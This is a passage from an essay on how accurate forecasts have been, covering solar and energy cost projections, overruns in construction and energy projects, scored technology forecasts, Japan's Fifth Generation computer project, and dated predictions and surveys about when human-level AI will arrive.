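The other half is harder, as an earlier extrapolation shows. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), Farmer, who also co-wrote Way and colleagues, and Lafond fitted a trend of 42.5 per cent annual growth to thirty years of solar data. If the trend continued, solar would supply 20 per cent of the world's energy by 2027. They presented this only as an extrapolation, and it was much too fast. If the 2,800 GW installed by the end of 2025 produces about 13 per cent of its maximum output,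 it supplies between 2 and 5 per cent of the world's energy, depending on how one compares electricity with fuel. The trend implied about 11 per cent by then. Solar capacity grew by about 28 per cent a year between 2018 and 2025, which was slower than before. Solar therefore grew much faster than the IEA projected, but more slowly than its early trend implied.

Experts have done worse than trend models at forecasting energy technology costs. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested earlier expert forecasts and four trend models against actual 2019 costs for six energy technologies. The models started from similar dates to the expert forecasts, at most ten years before 2019. Their central estimates were closer than the experts' for five of the six technologies, and their ranges contained the actual cost much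 more often. The experts' ranges were generally too narrow. In five of the six cases, both the experts and the models overestimated the cost.

CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* warns against reading too much into this. The six technologies are a small sample from one industry and one period, when policies in many countries were pushing costs down together. Way also helped develop the trend method that came out ahead. But a larger set of battery forecasts points the same way. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* describes a database of 1,100 expert forecasts about electric trucks, which together predicted that battery packs would cost around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Packs reached that price in 2024.

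### Testing the explanation

Small units alone do not produce a learning curve like that of solar panels. Solar water heaters are small, simple and factory-made, yet annual installations worldwide have been below their peak since the early 2010s. The PFBR's core needs more than 39,000 small, identical fuel pins, and the difficulty of making them helped delay the reactor. The pins contain plutonium and the DAE makes them for a single customer, so there was never a mass market with rival factories to drive the price down.

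Electrolysers, which use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen, are a closer comparison. They consist of stacks of repeated cells, and their makers hope costs will fall as solar's did. But Way and colleagues found the cost record for electrolysers so short and erratic that the forecasts were less accurate than for the other three technologies. A plant also needs pumps, power equipment and construction work, and *The structure of technological learning* shows that different reasonable assumptions about how those parts get cheaper lead to very different cost projections, even with the same learning rate.

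Complexity and custom work may matter more than size. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 study by Sievert and colleagues, who asked experts to rate how complicated a technology's parts were and how much each site needed its own design. They used the ratings, without any cost estimates from the experts, to predict how fast costs should fall. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, which uses mirrors to heat a fluid, the predicted ranges overlapped with the actual costs by 83 to 100 per cent. The breeder fits this pattern because it is both complicated and custom-built.

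A forecaster can judge a technology's complexity in advance, but it is still difficult to predict which technologies will keep getting cheaper. Way and colleagues stress that most never show a sustained fall in cost. After inflation, fossil fuels cost about what they did 140 years ago, carbon capture has not become cheaper in fifty years of commercial use, and nuclear power has become more expensive. Even solar costs rose for a few years before 2010, because factories ran short of purified silicon. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* records that industry experts correctly expected the rise to be brief, but an analyst who saw only those years could reasonably have expected costs to stop falling.

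India met its first solar target early and its second late. In January 2010 the government launched a National Solar Mission that aimed for 20 GW by 2022. India got there in early 2018, a stretch factor of about 0.6. In 2015 the government had raised the 2022 target to 100 GW. India had about 63 GW at the end of 2022 and passed 100 GW in January 2025, a stretch factor of about 1.3. The technology was the same both times and panels became cheaper throughout, but the second target was five times as large as the first and had the same deadline.

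Even the late target compares well with the nuclear programme. If the 37.7 GW of solar capacity that India added in 2025 averages about a fifth of its maximum output, it will produce roughly as much electricity in a year as all of the country's reactors.

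## What larger samples of projects and forecasts show

A writer can make energy technology look slow by citing India's breeders, which ran late, or fast by citing solar power, which arrived early. Several researchers have instead gathered hundreds or thousands of cases and scored them all by the same rule. Some compared construction projects with their budgets and schedules, and others compared old predictions about technology with what happened.

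### Overruns in construction projects

The largest collection of projects is Bent Flyvbjerg's. Flyvbjerg, the scholar behind reference class forecasting, had more than 16,000 projects in it when he and the journalist Dan Gardner published the book *How Big Things Get Done* in 2023. They range from Olympic Games to nuclear power stations and go back to 1910, according to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*. Only 8.5 per cent of them met both their budget and their schedule, and only 0.5 per cent of all projects also delivered the benefits their backers had promised, as The Economist's *Why do big projects go wrong* (2023) reported. By July 2026 the collection had grown to more than 22,000 projects, and the share that achieved all three was still about 0.5 per cent, according to Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026).

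These totals are a poor measure of delay. The 91.5 per cent would be the same if all those projects had opened on time but overspent, and a project that opened a week late counts the same as one that opened fifteen years late. Results also vary greatly by type of project. *How big energy projects get done*, an article about the book, puts solar, wind and transmission lines among the best kinds of big project and nuclear power among the worst.

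*Risk, innovation, electricity infrastructure and construction cost overruns* (Sovacool, Gilbert and Nugent, 2014) covers a more specialised sample of 401 power plants and transmission lines in 57 countries, dating from 1936 to 2014. Together these cost $388 billion more than planned, and the mean overrun was 66.3 per cent, according to a companion article, *An international comparative assessment of construction cost overruns for electricity infrastructure*. *Construction cost overruns and electricity infrastructure*, by the same team, reports that about three in four projects went over budget and 39 came in exactly on budget, which leaves about sixty under budget.

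In March 2025 Benjamin Sovacool and Hanee Ryu of Boston University published results for 662 projects in 83 countries. The projects cost $1.358 trillion against budgets of $812 billion, about two-thirds more, but the average project overran by only 40.6 per cent, according to Power Magazine. The total overrun is higher than the average because bigger projects overran by a larger percentage. Paul Day reported for Air Quality News that the risk of cost escalation was markedly higher for projects above 1,561 megawatts. The average overrun is well below the 66.3 per cent in the 2014 sample. Both samples go back to 1936, so the most likely reason is a different mix of projects rather than a sudden improvement among builders.

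The average nuclear plant in the 2025 sample cost 102.5 per cent more than planned, according to Boston University's summary, while solar and transmission projects often finished early or under budget, so an average for all energy projects describes neither group. The PFBR's approved cost has risen by 134 per cent without adjusting for inflation, which is not very far from the average overrun for nuclear plants.

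The Indian reactor's delay is an extreme case. pv magazine's *Nuclear power carries highest investment risk, solar shows lowest, say US researchers* (2025) reports that construction took 40 per cent longer than planned across the whole sample, a delay of about two years. The 40 per cent is suspiciously close to the average cost overrun and may be that figure repeated by mistake, so the two-year figure is safer. If both figures are right, the average stretch factor from the start of construction was about 1.4.

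Researchers have published much more about cost than about time. An auditor can check spending against an approved budget, but a schedule has several milestones, as the PFBR's did, and officials can move them without asking anyone. Sovacool and his co-authors treat delay largely as a possible cause of higher costs. In the 2014 sample, dams, nuclear plants and transmission lines cost more when they took longer to build, according to Grist's *Wind and solar are much less financially risky than other power projects*. In the 2025 sample, cost overruns rose sharply once a project ran more than 87.5 per cent over its planned time.

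Both samples include only finished projects. Neither could have included the PFBR, which was still under construction in 2014 and in 2024, or Clinch River, which Congress stopped before it was built. The average delay therefore leaves out many of the longest delays and every cancelled project.

Another kind of selection happens before construction starts and has the opposite effect. Suppose five companies each propose a plant that will really cost $100 million, and their estimates are $80, $90, $100, $110 and $120 million. The estimates are right on average, but if the government picks the cheapest, the plant overruns by 25 per cent, and only that plant enters the sample. The same thing happens with dates when buyers prefer early ones. Overruns on approved projects can therefore be large even if engineers in general are not optimistic. A promoter who knows how the government chooses also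 has a reason to lower the estimate.

### Hydrogen plants that missed their opening date

A better sample would start from a list made before anyone knew the outcomes. *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap* (Odenweller and Ueckerdt, 2025) uses such a list for plants that make hydrogen by splitting water with renewable electricity. It tracks 190 projects due to open in 2023 through successive editions of the IEA's project database. Developers had announced 4.3 GW for 2023 in the 2021 edition, 2.6 GW in the 2022 edition and 1.0 GW in the next. On time, 0.3 GW opened, or 7 per cent of the 2021 figure. The same share for projects due in 2022 was 6 per cent.

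The 7 per cent figure overstates how much of the capacity on the 2021 list opened on time. It is calculated by dividing all the capacity that opened on time by the capacity on the list, but virtually none of the listed capacity opened on time. Developers postponed 86 per cent of it, and the other 14 per cent disappeared from the database. Most of the 0.3 GW that opened on time therefore seems to have come from projects that developers announced later, which had less time to go wrong. Of the capacity on the 2022 list, 3 per cent opened on time.

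Many of these announcements were more like bids for subsidies than forecasts. Projects that still lacked a final investment decision almost never opened on schedule. Even of the capacity on the 2022 list that already had financing or was under construction, only 8 per cent opened on time. Odenweller and Ueckerdt suggest that supply problems after the pandemic, Europe's energy crisis and rising interest rates may have made 2022 and 2023 unusually bad, and they leave open whether such failure rates are normal. They also point out that research has not found similar failure rates for solar and wind.

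### How often technology forecasts come true

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate each one on a five-point scale. About 45 of the 100 received passing ratings. The panel gave high marks to the forecasts of pervasive business computing and satellite broadcasts to homes, and its lowest to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

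About 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct, against less than half in other fields. Albright attributes the difference to computers already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to extend. Kay (1998) similarly observed in *The future is not what it used to be* that someone who projected the pace of change forward from 1966 would have greatly overestimated progress in materials, transport and medicines, and underestimated it only in electronics.

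Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, tried to work out how confident Kahn and Wiener had been in their main list of 100 items. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates. They also gave a second list of 25 "less likely" possibilities, which they rated at even odds, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range is odds of five to one, or 83 per cent, so each item on the main list should have had a better chance than that. Kahn and Wiener said in the book that they were not trying to predict the future, and Muehlhauser concedes that their wording is ambiguous. But if the 100 items were forecasts, Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident.

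Predictions from an earlier period were about as accurate. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with the outcomes and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Technical expertise made little difference to accuracy.

Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, scored a larger and more varied set of forecasts for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. The foundation's staff chose 17 reports, nearly all from 1964 to 1990. Mullins's team extracted 769 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, and could establish the outcome for 435. A forecast passed if the actual wait was within 30 per cent of the predicted wait, a stretch factor between 0.7 and 1.3, so a ten-year forecast could be up to three years out in either direction. India's plan for 8,000 MW and the IEA's solar projections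 would all have failed.

Of the 435 forecasts, 152 (35 per cent) passed. Mullins estimated that a random guess would pass 21 per cent of the time. Forecasts that extrapolated numerical trends did best, at 48 per cent, and expert opinion did much worse, at 16 per cent. Mullins concludes that every method beats guessing, but expert opinion scored below his estimate for guessing, and the statistical test shows only that this shortfall could be chance. Nearly all of the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 survey by RAND, an American research organisation, so they are weak evidence about experts in general.

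Kott and Perconti (2018) got a much better result in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They collected 81 forecasts of military technology for 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, one of them an adventure novel by a US Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists scored the forecasts, mostly as 0 or 1 but with some partial credit, and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about sensors, communications and other information technology averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection. This resembles Albright's split between computers and everything else.

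| Study | Forecasts scored | Years ahead | What counted as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | Up to 33 | A good average mark from eight judges | About 45% |
| Mullins | 435 | 10 or more | Event within 30% of the predicted wait | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | 20–30 | A working version anywhere by 2020 | 76% |

The scoring rules account for much of the spread. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as correct if any advanced country had a tested prototype of the technology, an experimental system in use or a product on sale by 2020. A forecast would pass even if the technology had arrived twenty years early or no army had adopted it. They also removed the forecasters' caveats, turning "possible if research succeeds" into a plain prediction, which should have lowered the score. The judges worked for the Army, which relies on such forecasts to plan its research, though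 Kott and Perconti could not have found many qualified judges elsewhere.

### Late, early or never

Construction projects usually finish later than planned. For technology and other long-range forecasts, Mullins found that events were as likely to come before the predicted date as after it. On average, forecasts based on numerical trends gave dates about half a year too early, while expert forecasts gave dates six years too late.

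This calculation covers only events that happened. Of the 423 forecasts in the statistical analysis, 236 have a date of occurrence to compare with the prediction. The other 187 make up more than two-thirds of the failures. Some of them predicted a quantity, such as a rate of economic growth, and can be wrong without being late. Others predicted technologies that had still not arrived, which makes them censored cases like India's unbuilt breeders. Mullins had also dropped twelve forecasts with extreme errors, all apparently more than 23 years late. Including all these cases would tilt the record towards lateness by an unknown amount.

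The six-year figure for experts is also doubtful because some forecasts in the 1964 RAND survey seemed to describe things that already existed. One forecast was that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, but the bazooka dates from 1942. The RAND experts presumably meant something better, so counting the bazooka as an early arrival would make technological progress look faster than it was.

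Lists of expected inventions are biased in the opposite direction. Kahn and Wiener's list can include inventions that failed to appear, but not inventions that nobody thought of. Kott and Perconti consider this the most serious limitation of their study. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* cites mobile telephones and computers as technologies whose success surprised even some of their promoters. *A brief history of the future of manufacturing* (Youtie, Shapira and colleagues, 2007) reviewed fifty years of American forecasts and found errors of both kinds. The integrated factory systems of the 1980s fell short of expectations, and manufacturers adopted the internet in the 1990s much faster than forecasters had expected. The IEA's solar error is easy to see because the agency published a number for every future year, which the actual figure could exceed.

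### Forecasts that nobody can score

Mullins could not establish what had happened for more than 40 per cent of the usable forecasts. Muehlhauser, who had commissioned the study, concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that it is hard to learn much from old long-range forecasts. Many are too vague. A 1964 forecast was for a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which the internet fulfilled this depends on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Precise forecasts can also be hard to check. Checking a 1967 forecast of how many Americans would be 14 or older in 2000 required guesswork, because the two available sources disagreed and one started at age 15.

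Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities. Someone who is right half the time is well calibrated if they claimed 50 per cent confidence but overconfident if they claimed 90. Usually nobody asked a comparison group the same questions at the time, so it is unclear how difficult the forecasts were. And as far as Muehlhauser could tell, the people behind even the best-known exercises never checked their results, which suggests accuracy mattered little to them.

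The forecasts that survive this filter tend to concern things that governments count. Nearly a third of Mullins's 435 forecasts are about population, and 41 per cent of those passed, the highest share of the six subjects. Population changes slowly, so the surviving record may look somewhat better than the full one would. Self-assessment raises scores further. The futurist blog Hinesight gives about 67 per cent for a group of colleagues and reports that the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78 per cent, compared with the 45 per cent that Kahn and Wiener got from an outside panel.

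### Accuracy over longer horizons

In Mullins's sample, the pass rate was 34 per cent for forecasts ten years ahead, 33 per cent for 11 to 20 years and 37 per cent beyond that. The 30 per cent rule allows an error of three years on a ten-year forecast and nine years on a thirty-year one, so the similar pass rates mean that errors in years grew roughly in proportion to the horizon.

Kott and Perconti report that in an earlier study by the same firm, which applied the same rule to technology forecasts, the pass rate fell from 38 or 39 per cent for forecasts up to ten years ahead to 14 per cent for those further out. Subject matter can't explain the difference between the two studies, since 37 per cent of the technology forecasts in the later study passed. The choice of documents might explain it. Among the eight documents that supplied more than 20 scored forecasts each to the later study,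 the pass rate ranged from 16 per cent for the RAND survey to 68 per cent for a NASA report on the future of space, so adding or removing one document of that size could noticeably change the overall rate.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided several of these problems by asking people for probabilities on precise questions and then waiting for the outcomes. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997, looking 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Both groups estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers after a test explosion. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that particular borders would change.

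The researchers used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. A forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and a forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25. On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and non-specialists 0.057. On borders, specialists averaged 0.097 and non-specialists 0.092, so expertise gave no advantage. Errors grew with the horizon on both subjects, by about 0.002 a year for nuclear weapons and 0.005 for borders. Over the twenty years between the shortest and longest forecasts, that adds about 0.04 for nuclear weapons and 0.10 for borders.

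Even so, the longest forecasts were informative. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up paper, reports another measure, the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that did not, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. On the 25-year nuclear forecasts, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89. Forecasters erred in both directions, overestimating the spread of nuclear weapons and underestimating how often borders would move.

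The nuclear result depends on very few events. Only five of the 42 questions had a positive outcome over 25 years, and these came from three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, two of which were on both lists and so counted twice. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance, and concede that they were "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". The forecasters had only about a minute for each country and could give probabilities only in steps of 10 per cent. They answered zero 65 per cent of the time.

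Most forecasters raised their probabilities too little for longer periods. If an event has a 10 per cent chance of happening in the next five years and the risk stays constant, its chance of happening within 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. Most people who started at 10 per cent or more gave lower figures for the longer periods than this formula implies. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that they stuck too closely to their first number. The forecasters may instead have expected the risk to fall over time, but Tetlock and colleagues doubt that it fell between 1997 and 2022.

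## Early AI predictions and Japan's Fifth Generation project

AI's closest counterpart to India's three-stage programme is Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, a government plan with a deadline for building computers that could reason and converse. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry had a committee study the idea from 1979, and in 1982 it founded an institute, ICOT, to carry out a ten-year plan. ICOT finished about a year late and built most of the hardware it had promised, but its machines could not hold a conversation and computer companies did not want them.

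### The ten-year plan

The committee worked under JIPDEC, a non-profit computing body with government and industry backing, and set out its aims in JIPDEC's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981). It expected the new computers to be in wide use in the 1990s. People would speak to them in everyday language and show them pictures and documents. The computers would learn, draw inferences from stored knowledge, translate between languages and write programs from a plain description of what the user wanted. The committee also hoped they would help with energy shortages and the cost of an ageing population.

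The technical plan was narrower. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) reprints an account of it by Koichi Furukawa, one of the project's researchers. The plan called for three years of basic research, four years of work on subsystems, and three years on a complete prototype with about 1,000 processors running in parallel. The prototype was supposed to make between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences per second (LIPS), where an inference is one step of reasoning, such as applying a rule to a fact.

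ICOT could meet its prototype target by its own work, but the expectation that people would be talking to computers in the 1990s was closer to a forecast. ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* called logical inference the "kernel function" of future information processing. ICOT therefore chose logic programming, in which the programmer supplies facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. For example, a computer given the facts that Ann is Bob's parent and Bob is Carl's parent, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, can work out that Ann is Carl's grandparent. The forecast rested on the planners' expectation that a machine with enough knowledge, making enough of these inferences per second, would be able to understand speech and solve hard problems.

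### What happened to the goals

| Goal | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A parallel programming language based on logic | March 1992 | Met |
| About 1,000 processors | March 1992 | Met in 1992, adding several machines together |
| 100 million to 1 billion LIPS | March 1992 | Reached the bottom of the range |
| Complete prototype, tested and improved | March 1992 | Met a year late |
| Translation between languages | 1990s | Met later by other means |
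| Conversation in everyday language | 1990s | Met by other means in the 2020s |
| Programs written from a plain description | 1990s | Met by other means in the 2020s |
| Prolog, the leading logic language, as the project's basis | From 1982 | Dropped for a new language |
| The new machines in wide use | 1990s | Never |

The hardware record is good by the standards of the breeder programmes. The final stage took four years instead of three, which extended the project from ten years to eleven, a stretch factor of 1.1. In October 1989 ICOT showed American scientists a machine with 16 processors and said it had one with 64 in Japan. Chris Mead, the editor of a newsletter on Japanese technology, called that "quite a step down from 1,000", according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Fifth-Generation Computer' Makes U.S. Debut* (1989). But the plan had left the full prototype to the last stage, which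 had only just begun, and ICOT did reach about 1,000 processors. Tärnlund, in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, put the prototype's speed at 100 million logical inferences per second (LIPS) and ranked the research with the best in the world.

The project cost 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). The Los Angeles Times had described it as a multibillion-dollar effort comparable to the American moon landing. If the early hopes assumed spending on that scale, they depended partly on money that never came. But more money would probably have bought more processors, which the project did not lack.

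### The premise and the machines

Kazuhiro Fuchi, who ran the project, told reporters in 1989 that its main goal was now parallel processing, not language comprehension. So ICOT never fully tested whether logic could produce a machine that converses. Its best applications still suggest that its machines lacked knowledge, which faster inference could not supply unless people wrote it down. The institute's theorem prover sped up almost in proportion to the number of processors and settled some open problems in a branch of algebra, according to Uchida's *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project* (1994). A theorem prover starts with a few exact axioms and needs a great deal of searching, which suits a fast inference machine. But to improve ICOT's legal reasoning system, researchers needed people to write down many more cases and rules. Uchida, who worked at ICOT, conceded that its ultimate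 goal was "still very far away".

ICOT also gave up Prolog's automatic search to make logic programs run in parallel. When one rule fails, Prolog backs up and tries another. Coordinating that search over hundreds of processors is difficult, so ICOT designed a language in which the program commits to one rule and discards the others. According to *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022), the project seems to have hoped to restore the search later but never did, and researchers elsewhere did most of the work on running Prolog itself in parallel.

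Large language models, the systems that eventually conversed with people, learn from enormous amounts of text by adjusting billions of numbers rather than following hand-written rules. They need thousands of processors working in parallel, as ICOT's planners had foreseen, but those processors do arithmetic, which the 1981 report had treated as the old, limiting use of computers.

If the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 counts as the date when computers could converse in everyday language, the wait from 1981 was 41 years. The committee had implied a wait of 10 to 18 years, since it hoped the new systems would first appear after ten years and its forecast extended to the end of the 1990s. The stretch factor is therefore between 2.3 and 4.1. Neither the progress of ICOT's hardware nor the project's failure would have helped anyone in 1992 predict that date, because the method that worked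 was not part of the plan. Breeders had similarly lost their purpose when prospectors found more uranium.

The commercial failure had a simpler cause, which was that ICOT's main software ran only on its own special machines. A MITI assessment committee rated the project's results highly as research but judged that companies could not sell them within a few years. *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009) blames Japanese companies for refusing to turn the hardware into products. Meanwhile, ordinary parallel computers had come onto the market. ICOT spent two more years, until March 1995, adapting its software to run on them, with its yearly budget down from 7.2 billion yen to 1.3 billion.

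Supporters say that critics judged the project by the wrong goals. Wolfgang Bibel, who evaluated the project, thought the public had mistaken a long-term vision for the final targets, though his *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992) also put the project's economic impact so far at close to zero. Nakamura and Shibuya argue in *Japan's technology policy* (1996) that its purpose was basic research for the world's benefit and never industrial competitiveness. Bibel is largely right about the targets. Nakamura and Shibuya's claim is harder to believe, since the 1981 report said the project would strengthen Japan's computer industry and give the country bargaining power.

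### Alarm abroad

Foreign observers took the vision seriously. *The Fifth Generation* (1983), by the AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck, warned Americans that Japan could take the lead in computing. *Creative Computing* (1984), an American magazine, told readers to expect machines that would make decisions and behave in ways people had thought exclusive to human reason. American companies formed a research consortium in Texas, and the US Defense Department spent about $1 billion over ten years on its own programme, which included self-steering tanks. Britain also started a programme.

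*The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* (Watkins) reproduces a June 1992 New York Times story reporting that the project had fizzled. According to the story, a path that looked wise in 1982 was at odds with the industry's direction ten years later, and Japan's ability to stay the course had become a liability. The people who raised the alarm had in effect made their own forecast by treating a rival's roadmap as a prediction of what the rival would achieve.

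### Predictions by the founders of AI

Individual researchers had been putting dates on AI predictions for twenty years before Japan did. On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon gave operations researchers in Pittsburgh a talk he had written with Allen Newell, later published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). The two had helped write one of the first programs that proved theorems, and they made four predictions for the next ten years. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints all four.

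The first prediction was that a computer would be the world's chess champion by 1967. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, almost thirty years late, a stretch factor of about 4. Many early researchers had thought that a machine able to play great chess would have captured the core of human intelligence. But Deep Blue could do nothing else, so chess turned out to be a poor milestone for progress in other abilities.

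The second prediction was that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. When this came true depends on which theorems count as important. ICOT's algebra results came no later than 1994, which would give a stretch factor of about 3.7. By 2026 AI systems had proved theorems that were clearly important, and using that date gives 6.9.

The third prediction, that critics would find considerable aesthetic value in computer music, is too vague to score. Simon said in the same talk that a competent judge already found one computer's compositions interesting. The fourth was that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs", as Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote it. That has not happened. The blog's version omits the last six words, which makes the prediction almost impossible to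 get wrong.

Simon's best-known prediction is that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date it to 1965, when it appeared in a book, but Muehlhauser (2016), in a separate review of old AI forecasts, traces it to 1960, which makes it due in 1980. Machines still could not do every kind of work in 2026, particularly manual work in untidy surroundings, so the stretch factor is at least 3.3. Muehlhauser thinks people exaggerate the claim, because Simon went on to say that humans would keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work and face-to-face services. This softens Simon's forecast about jobs but does little to soften his claim about capability, since people can have a comparative advantage even over machines that are better at everything.

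The British mathematician I. J. Good revised his forecast for machines more intelligent than people several times. In 1962 he guessed they would arrive in 1978, and by 1970 his guess was 1994, give or take ten years. The expected wait had grown from 16 years to 24, much as Japan's wait for commercial breeders lengthened with each plan.

Some of the famous predictions are doubtful. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article contained many errors, including calling Alan Turing "Ronald". The typical researcher was also more cautious than the famous predictions suggest. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 42 per cent expected computers with adult human intelligence to take more than 50 years. Another 32 per cent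 expected them in 20 to 50 years and 27 per cent within 20 years, and both of these groups had been proved wrong by 2022.

People had good reason to doubt early AI predictions at the time. Muehlhauser judges that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was largely right in 1965 about the limits of the methods then in use. In 1961 Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, suggested that translation and pattern recognition might need a new kind of computer, in which no single component had a simple, describable function. Modern neural networks fit that description well, but Shannon did not predict when such a computer would arrive.

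### Is AI always twenty years away?

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the standard study of such predictions. They used 257 statements about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and reduced each of the 95 to a single year. Predictions 16 to 25 years ahead were the most common, accounting for 21 of the 62 they classed as expert and 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert. Experts often disagreed by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else, and that current predictions looked just like the 15 that had already failed. They found no support for the joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death.

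The comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the column used for the comparison recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and several others therefore appeared in both groups. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) accepted the correction and attributed the error to a misunderstanding between him and Armstrong about the data.

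Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them. Among researchers working specifically on human-level AI, 54 per cent of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47 per cent for futurists, 27 per cent for other AI researchers and 13 per cent for everybody else. The predictions still clustered in the first three groups. People who choose to work on human-level AI probably already expect it sooner than most, so these differences do not show which group knew more.

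AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out a subtler flaw in the comparison with failed predictions. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, equal numbers of people predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By 2011, all three of the ten-year predictions have failed, along with two of the twenty-year ones and one of the thirty-year ones. The failed predictions look more optimistic than the full set, even though people predicted the same way each time. So if the failed predictions in the real data resemble the full set, the way people predict must have changed. A direct comparison found that predictions from before and after 2000 looked much the same, apart from six made before 1980, all of which were unusually optimistic.

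AI Impacts also removed duplicates and doubtful entries, which left 65 predictions (*MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*). Muehlhauser found that 46 of these came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. People with exciting things to say are also more likely to make public statements. AI Impacts (2015) estimated very roughly that public statements give dates up to a decade earlier than surveys of similar people.

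A forecaster can say every year that AI is twenty years away without being inconsistent. If they believe AI has a 3.4 per cent chance of arriving each year, however long it has already taken, their median wait will always be twenty years. The officials who kept promising the PFBR in about a year had no such defence, because they were estimating when a particular list of jobs would be finished. An AI forecaster who claims to be following a trend, or working through a known list of obstacles, is in the same position as the officials and should be able to name a date that gets closer as the years pass.

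## Dated forecasts of AI capabilities since 2016

Since 2016, forecasters have mostly expected AI to get good at mathematics, programming and written tests later than it did, and to take over driving, radiology and housework sooner than it has. Most of their dates for AI that can do everything a person can do are between 2027 and the 2060s, so nobody can score those yet.

### Surveys of AI researchers

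Katja Grace has led three surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences, in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The latest, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), had 2,778 respondents. The main question was when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible. The term means unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to ignore whether anyone would use such machines and assume that science would continue without a major disruption.

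Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and read off the year in which the average reached a given probability.

| Survey | 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance | 50% chance that all occupations can be automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
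| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

The median date moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2060 in 2022, then to 2047 in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 38 and then to 24. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a separate 2019 survey, gave 2060. Some of its respondents had also answered in 2016, and their combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076, though the group was so small that this could be chance.

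The wording of the question strongly affects the answers. Respondents expected machines to be able to do every job about seventy years later than every task, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues also asked half the respondents for the year when the chance would reach 50 per cent, and the other half for the chance by a given year. The middle date was 17 years away for the first group and 34 for the second. The 2047 date combines the two, and using either wording alone would have moved it by seven to ten years.

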